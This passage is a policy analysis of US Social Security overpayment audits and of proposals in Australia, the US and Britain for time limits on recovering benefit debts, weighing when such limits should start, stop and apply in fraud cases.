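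SSA OIG's *Audit Finds Social Security Processed Small Overpayments It Could Not Cost-Effectively Recover* projects that SSA spent $4.6 million processing nearly 16,000 debts worth $2.6 million. SSA would have lost $2 million even if every debtor had paid in full. The loss is trivial for an agency of this size, but it seems to benefit no one. After a similar audit in 2015, SSA agreed to calculate its collection costs properly, but it had still not done so. It said it lacked the resources for a new system to track the work. The Empire Justice Center reported that auditors also found SSA sometimes sent more notices than its policy required.

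The August audit, SSA OIG's *Recovery Efforts for Deceased Beneficiaries’ Overpayments* (2026), covered larger debts. It identified 17,979 adults who had died between December 2022 and December 2024 owing at least $2,000 each, about $240 million in all. SSA can recover such a debt from money it still owed the dead person, the lump-sum death payment to survivors, the benefits of relatives on the same earnings record, or the estate.

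In a random sample of 125 people, SSA staff had broken the agency's rules in 59 cases. They had not sought repayment from the estates of 40 people or the relatives of 15, and they had paid four families small death benefits that they should have withheld. The auditors projected that SSA could pursue about $106 million in debts across 8,486 people.

SSA would probably recover much less. It had already tried and failed to collect $559,539 from 39 other estates in the sample. Of the 40 estates it had missed, it found that 15 did not exist, and 23 cases were still pending in May 2026. It had more success with relatives, transferring $163,305 in debts to people who drew benefits on the same records. Better enforcement would therefore fall partly on widows and widowers, who may already be losing income because of the death.

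SSA requires staff to start looking for a dead person's estate within two years of the death, and only for debts of $3,000 or more. After two years, SSA may no longer be able to recover the money from the estate, even if the person clearly owed it.

### Earnings alerts that nobody finished

The September 2026 audit concerned a much larger sum. SSI payments fall as earnings rise, so SSA's computer issues an alert when tax or state wage data don't match the agency's record. An employee should contact the recipient and correct the payments. Bureaucracy Times' *The $664 Million SSA Chose Not to Collect* (2026), a blog's account of the audit, reports 417,291 recipients had at least one alert waiting in September 2024. Auditors drew a random sample of 100.

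| What staff had done | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Resolved the alerts fully | 20 |
| Closed them without recording all the earnings that mattered | 17 |
| Never started or never finished the review | 63 |

By April 2025 the unfinished alerts had been pending for an average of 733 days, nine of them for more than five years. The auditors estimated from the sample that SSA had overpaid about 333,800 people by roughly $1 billion in total, or about $3,000 each. About $664 million of that is now beyond the reopening limit unless the agency finds fraud or similar fault.

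Under the limit, SSA can recover much less if it reviews an alert late. Suppose an alert appears in January 2020. If an employee reviews it within six months, SSA can go back two years from the alert, to January 2018. If nobody reviews it until January 2026, SSA can go back only to January 2024, and the recipient keeps anything overpaid before that.

In the auditors' 2021 review, the finality rules seemed to cost recipients more than they cost the public. The earnings alerts alone would reverse that result, although a wage audit was always likely to find mostly overpayments.

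The audit also gives reason to doubt that a time limit makes an agency work faster. SSA stood to lose money with each month of delay, but its staff still did not finish the reviews. A 2012 audit had found the same problem and put the preventable or recoverable overpayments at about $110 million. This time, neither the auditors nor the agency's own experts could explain why the reviews were unfinished. SSA replied that some of the cases were not yet due for review and that it had already corrected others. The limit did protect recipients from old bills averaging about $2,000.

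Clearing the alerts takes staff, and SSA has lost many. More than 8,000 employees left in 15 months, according to a think tank that Arshad cites, and the Congressional Research Service counted 49,683 employees at the end of February 2026. The think tank calls this the smallest workforce since 1967. The agency now relies more on payroll data. Since 2025 it has been able to get monthly wage data from payroll companies if the recipient agrees, which could reveal a new job within weeks. The companies' data cover about two-thirds of American non-farm payroll.

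In July 2026, the Social Security Administration credited new initiatives with reducing improper payments (*Social Security Announces Significant Improvements in the SSI Program*, 2026). The auditors' report that month showed SSI's error rate rising in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but its figures end before the initiatives began.

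## Proposals for a fixed time limit on benefit debts, 2016 to 2026

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) lost the chance to recover about $664 million in Supplemental Security Income because its staff did not finish processing earnings alerts before the time limit for reopening decisions passed. Once SSA has established a debt, however, it has no general deadline for collecting it. Australia has had no such deadline since 2016, and legislators in both countries have proposed one.

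### Australia's six-year limit

Australia's government used to have six years to start court proceedings over a benefit debt. Crikey reported that two ministers, Christian Porter and Alan Tudge, announced in March 2016 that they would remove the limit. Parliament removed it later that year in an act that combined many budget savings measures. At the time, Centrelink was expanding Robodebt and beginning to demand old debts in large numbers.

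When the Royal Commission called for the limit's return in 2023, the government accepted the idea "in principle". According to the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), the government would consider time limits for raising debts as well as recovering them. That could go further than the commission's proposal, which concerned court proceedings, because a limit on raising debts would stop Centrelink from sending a demand once the limit had passed. In November 2024 the government still listed this work as ongoing.

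Other members of parliament tried to legislate the limit themselves. Within a year of the commission's report, the Greens proposed adding the six-year limit to a government welfare bill, and Labor senators voted against it. On 25 August 2025 the Greens introduced a bill with a six-year limit, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens celebrate win on welfare debts* (2025). The independent member Andrew Wilkie introduced another in the lower house the same day. His bill would also require a person to check any debt above A$2,000 before it took effect, according to The Australia Institute's *The independent member for Indi, Helen Haines, seconds Andrew Wilkie’s bill* (2025). Wilkie's bill was still waiting for a vote in April 2026.

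Wilkie proposed a time limit again in October 2025, in amendments to the bill that validated income apportionment. The Australian House of Representatives (2025) rejected them without a recorded vote, and its minutes include no reasons. The Senate then accepted only the government's changes to the bill, according to the Parliamentary Library.

The government says it is waiting mainly because it wants to address the commission's concerns about debt comprehensively. This is a fair reason to refuse a hurried amendment, since a badly drafted limit could do harm. It was less convincing by late 2025, when the government had written a bill with detailed rules for wages earned as long ago as 1991. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* recounts that the government also argued, in the bill's human rights statement, that the state should be able to recover public money it had paid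 incorrectly. The government made this argument to defend validating old debts, but it also applies to a time limit.

The bill let Centrelink go on collecting A$636 million from 76,000 people, according to the Australian Greens' *Additional Comments* on the Senate inquiry. That is about A$8,400 each, far more than the typical apportionment debt of A$330. All the debts relate to benefits from before 7 December 2020, so a six-year limit counted from the date of payment would by now bar recovery of almost all the money, unless Parliament exempted debts that Centrelink had already raised.

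The government chose to waive small debts instead of ending the recovery of old ones. When the waiver for debts under A$250 took effect in March 2026, the minister, Tanya Plibersek, said it would stop Services Australia wasting money on recovering small debts, according to The Nightly's *Government wipes 1.2 million Centrelink debts as waiver threshold raised*. The waiver does not help someone with an old debt of A$8,400. Advocates quoted by Medianet that month welcomed the changes but again asked for the six-year limit. There is no sign that Parliament had restored it by December 2026.

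### The American proposals

SSA came close to setting a limit itself. Early in 2024 its commissioner, Martin O'Malley, told KFF Health News that he wanted to limit how far back the agency could go to recover overpayments. He did not mention the idea in his Senate testimony on 20 March, but between the hearings he said that SSA was still working on it and might have to change a regulation, according to Kiplinger's *Social Security Chief Testifies in Senate About Plans to Stop ‘Clawback Cruelty’*. He had not settled on a period, but noted that other agencies tended to look back four years. He expected an announcement within a few months. A year later, legislators were still describing SSA's look-back period as indefinite.

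Laurence Kotlikoff, a Boston University economist who has written about these debts, suggested a much shorter limit of 18 months. He thought SSA should bear the cost of any mistake it could not find in that time, and pointed out that repaying even 18 months of benefits could make people lose their homes.

Members of Congress from both parties have introduced bills with longer time limits. If SSA wrongly pays someone a disability benefit of $1,500 a month for many years, the person could owe $27,000 even under the shortest limit.

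| Proposal | Limit | What SSA must do in time | Most it could reclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlikoff, March 2024 | 18 months | Find its mistake | $27,000 |
| Carey and Sykes, August 2024 | Three years | Find the overpayment | $54,000 |
| Golden and Bacon, November 2026 | Six years | Notify the person | $108,000 |
| Gallego and Cassidy, March 2025 | Ten years | Find the overpayment | $180,000 |

The bill from Representatives Mike Carey and Emilia Sykes would apply its three-year limit only to overpayments that SSA caused (ThinkAdvisor, *New Bill Sets 3-Year Time Limit on Social Security Clawbacks*, 2024). That condition could exclude most debts, because SSA usually records late reporting by the recipient as the cause, even if its own staff were slow to act on the report.

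The U.S. Senate's *Social Security Overpayment Relief Act* (2025) would bar SSA from recovering money it had paid ten or more years before it found the overpayment, whoever was at fault. Senators Ruben Gallego and Bill Cassidy sponsor the bill, which has a companion in the House. But the bill sets no deadline for collecting a debt once SSA has found the overpayment. If SSA found a nine-year-old overpayment in 2027, it could still withhold benefits for it in 2050.

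Representative Jared Golden joined the ten-year bill in March 2026, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, which lists no roll-call vote on it. On 19 November he and Representative Don Bacon introduced a stricter bill, the Children Are Relieved of Overpayments Act. It would stop SSA from collecting any retirement, disability, survivors' or SSI overpayment unless the agency had notified the person within six years of the payment, Arshad reports. It would also stop SSA from billing people for benefits they received as children on a disabled parent's record when SSA overpaid the parent.

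### Temi Aina's bill

In one case of late notice, SSA billed Temi Aina for four years of overpayments on her father's record that began in 2005, when she was 13. At that age, she could not have checked whether her father's benefit was right, reported a change to SSA or saved the money in case the agency wanted it back. By the time she was an adult with a tax refund, the relevant records were at least several years old and concerned someone else's benefits.

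Prompt notice would have given the family a chance to stop the overpayments, and the debt might have been a few hundred dollars instead of $11,681. The notice would also have gone to the adults who managed the household's money. She eventually got a waiver with a lawyer's help, but it covered only what SSA had not already taken.

The last overpayments date from about 2009. Under the six-year rule in the November bill, SSA would have had to notify her by about 2015, when she was 23. Under the ten-year bill, SSA would have had to find the overpayment by about 2019, but could then have billed her in any later year. The November bill's separate rule for children would protect someone in her position more reliably than either deadline, because it does not depend on when anyone noticed the error.

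### The case for a limit

People lose the evidence they need to dispute a debt. Andrew Wilkie argued in the October 2025 debate that most people would have lost or thrown away their papers after six years, and that even the tax office requires people to keep records for only five years. Centrelink had told recipients to keep payslips for six months. Someone who kept them only that long would have no payslips for most of the period that a six-year limit leaves open.

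An alternative to a fixed limit is to require the agency to prove old debts and drop any it cannot prove. This would be more accurate than a fixed date. Services Australia lacked the information to recalculate a third of the apportionment debts in its main sample, and those debts would presumably fail under such a rule. But someone would have to examine each case, and a recipient without records could not tell whether the agency's were wrong. In 2023 Australia's tax office wrote to more than 28,000 people about historic debts without explaining how or when the debts had arisen. O'Brien and Chen report that this made the debts difficult to verify or challenge, and the office suspended the campaign. A fixed limit would spare people such disputes over the oldest debts, but the agency should still have to produce evidence for newer ones.

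Recipients' reliance on the money also supports a time limit, mainly because a long delay lets the error continue. Someone who learns after two months that her benefit is too high can look for a cheaper flat or more hours of work, but after six years she has long been making decisions based on the wrong income. Whether she has spent the money is a weaker reason to treat old debts differently, because people on low incomes usually spend a benefit within the month. Unlike a waiver, a time limit protects recipients without an application, but it also protects those with $50,000 in the bank.

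Supporters also expect a limit to make agencies check sooner. In the Office of Rep. Mike Carey's *ICYMI Carey Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Prevent Social Security Clawbacks* (2024), Carey said that SSA should have to give up the money if it could not tell people about a mistake within three years. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Twelfth sitting) Debate* (2025), a British member of parliament similarly argued that protecting people from recovery would encourage the benefits department to get payments right the first time.

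The existing two-year limit did not get staff to open the unfinished SSI alerts. Part of the reason may be that SSA's official error figures leave out money it loses to the finality rules. If SSA published those losses every year, Congress would have a reason to ask about them. Without that and enough staff, a new deadline would probably protect recipients but change little inside the agency.

A deadline might even encourage bad notices. Suppose an agency has six years to notify people and a large backlog of mismatched wage records. The easiest way to preserve its right to collect would be to have a computer send everyone a demand in the last month. If these demands count as notice, the deadline will make accusations worse without making them earlier. To meet the deadline, an agency should therefore have to send a notice that explains when the overpayment happened, how the agency calculated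 it and how to dispute it. Many of SSA's current notices would not meet that standard.

### The case against

A time limit would cost public money because it would forgo some debts that people could repay. SSA's $23 billion in uncollected overpayments is a poor guide to the cost of any of these bills, because the total does not show how old the debts are or how much SSA would ever collect. Some debtors die, and some debts cost more to pursue than they bring in. At the March 2024 hearings, Senator Mike Braun wanted SSA to concentrate on preventing overpayments instead of "forgiving them once they occur". Prevention is better, but it does not help people who already have a debt from 2010.

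The objection about unequal treatment depends heavily on whether the limit applies to the whole debt or to each payment. Suppose SSA overpays two people by the same amount for the same period, and finds one error a month before the deadline and the other a month after. If the limit applies to the whole debt, as with SSA's four-year limit on reopening an insurance award, the first person owes everything and the second owes nothing. If it applies to each payment, the second person owes two fewer months of overpayments than the first. The ten-year bill and the November bill both count from each payment, so they would avoid the worst of this unfairness.

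The Royal Commission itself argued for equal treatment, since other creditors in Australia generally face a time limit. However, people choose most of their other creditors, and a shop that sells on credit can refuse a customer it does not trust, while a benefits agency must pay everyone who qualifies. The agency also has powers that a shop lacks, such as taking the money from a person's next payment. The comparison with private debts therefore supports a time limit more because the agency has many other ways to protect itself than because the debts are the same.

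Critics can also object that a limit rewards people who hide information for long enough. If a man conceals a job for ten years while drawing $1,500 a month in disability benefits, a six-year limit with no exception for fraud would let him keep four years of payments, or $72,000. Few people would defend that result, and most proposals avoid it by making an exception for fraud, which raises the problem of deciding who has committed it.

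Finally, a time limit could hurt people the agency has underpaid. SSA's existing rules on finality have left hundreds of millions of dollars in underpayments uncorrected. The American bills avoid this problem because they restrict only the recovery of overpayments. O'Malley's approach could have been riskier if SSA had shortened the periods in its reopening regulations. Those periods apply to errors in either direction, so underpaid people would also have had less time to seek a correction.

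### When the clock should start and stop

A six-year limit can mean very different things. Suppose an agency makes a mistake in an award in January 2015 and overpays a man by $200 a month until the end of 2018, a total of $9,600. It discovers the error at the start of 2020, notifies him at the start of 2023 and begins collecting at the start of 2024.

| How the law counts six years | What he owes |
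|---|---|
| From the original award to the notice | Nothing |
| From each payment to the start of collection | $2,400 |
| From each payment to the notice | $4,800 |
| From each payment to the agency's discovery | $9,600 |
| From the agency's discovery to the start of collection | $9,600 |

Counting the time limit from the original award is simple but works poorly for a benefit that lasts for decades. It would prevent recovery of an overpayment made last month if the mistake behind it was old enough.

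If the time limit starts when the agency discovers the debt, an agency can keep it from ever starting by not looking. It is also hard to say when an organisation has discovered something. An SSA earnings alert, for example, may appear years before an employee opens it, and the recipient has no way to know about either event. A law could start the time limit when the agency should have known about the debt, but lawyers would then argue over what a reasonable agency would have noticed.

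The date of payment is the best starting point for the time limit because it appears in bank records and neither side can change it. However, even a careful agency would lose money on errors that are hard to find. A limit of several years allows for such errors. Kotlikoff's 18 months might not, because much wage information reaches SSA only once a year and staff then have to investigate it.

The time limit should stop running when the agency gives the person proper notice, since that is when the person can start to respond. The American ten-year bill stops it when SSA makes a finding, which could be years before the person hears about it. The notice must also reach the person, but Michigan's periods run from the day the agency mails a notice, even if it goes to an old address. A rule based on notice should at least require the agency to check the address and try again when a letter is returned.

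The law then needs a second limit, on collection, or the agency could send a letter in time and wait thirty years to collect the debt. That limit has to cover every collection method. Australia's old limit concerned court proceedings, but an agency that can withhold benefits or seize a tax refund has little need to go to court. Britain has the same gap, since its benefits department faces a six-year limit in court but not on deductions from benefits. A clause proposed in the House of Lords would have applied the six-year limit to deductions too, counted from the date of payment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Debate* (2025).

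Wilkie told parliament that restoring Australia's limit would prevent Centrelink from suddenly raising debts on payments more than six years old. A limit would not prevent this if it covered only lawsuits or started when officials discovered the error.

### Fraud, and who must prove it

The Senate text of the American ten-year bill has no exception for fraud. It bars recovery "in any case" once ten years have passed. But the bill's sponsors, including Representative Zach Nunn, say it would not protect people who committed fraud (Office of Rep. Zach Nunn, *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Protect Social Security Benefits*, 2025).

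The omission could matter a great deal because, when an overpayment depends on reopening an old insurance award, SSA usually has only four years unless it finds fraud or similar fault, which roughly means knowingly giving false information or hiding facts. For those debts, honest recipients already have a shorter limit than the bill would give them, so it would most help people whom SSA accuses of dishonesty. Some of them will be innocent, but the sponsors plainly did not intend this result. The bill would do more for honest people where SSA doesn't need to reopen an old award.

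The three-year bill has the opposite problem. A person would lose its protection if the commissioner decided that they had ever defrauded the programme or been at similar fault, even if that had nothing to do with the debt. SSA could then collect a debt past the limit on the basis of its own finding. For example, a woman who hid two weeks' wages in 1998 could lose the limit on a debt caused entirely by SSA's mistake in 2020.

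A fraud exception to the time limit is dangerous when agencies can easily make findings of fraud. In Michigan, MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, and a finding of intentional falsehood removed the time limit on the debt. A safer rule would require the agency to show, with evidence about the particular overpayment, that the person knew the truth and hid it. Silence would not be enough, and if the person disputed the finding, the agency would have to prove its case to an independent judge. The longer period would apply only to the months that the deception affected.

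Lawmakers could also extend the limit in fraud cases instead of abolishing it. Germany generally gives agencies two years to withdraw a continuing benefit, but ten or more if the recipient was seriously at fault. An extension still lets the agency recover most of what a dishonest person took, and it does less harm than having no limit when the accusation is wrong.

Late reporting is harder to deal with, because many recipients report a new job a few months late without meaning to hide it, and an exception for everyone who contributed to an overpayment would remove most of the limit's effect. It would be better to start the time limit on the date of the late report for payments made before it. If a man told SSA about his job in June instead of January, the agency would have the full period from June to act on the earlier payments, but he would be protected once that period ended, even if staff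 had left his report in a queue.

### Whether the limit should bind only the agency

There are good reasons to give agencies less time to reclaim overpayments than recipients get to claim underpayments. The agency wrote the rules, holds most of the records and chose the computer program, while many recipients don't know that a mistake is possible. Germany already sets the two time limits separately, and its cap on arrears partly addresses the worry about unlimited claims against the state.

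A time limit that binds only the agency needs a rule for mistakes that cause both underpayments and overpayments. Suppose Centrelink counts a woman's wages in the wrong fortnight, so that it pays her A$100 too little in one fortnight and A$100 too much in the next. If the limit stops the agency from taking the overpayment into account, she can claim A$100 in arrears although she received the right amount overall. The agency should be able to offset the overpayment against the arrears when both come from the same mistake, but not to use an old overpayment to create a new debt.
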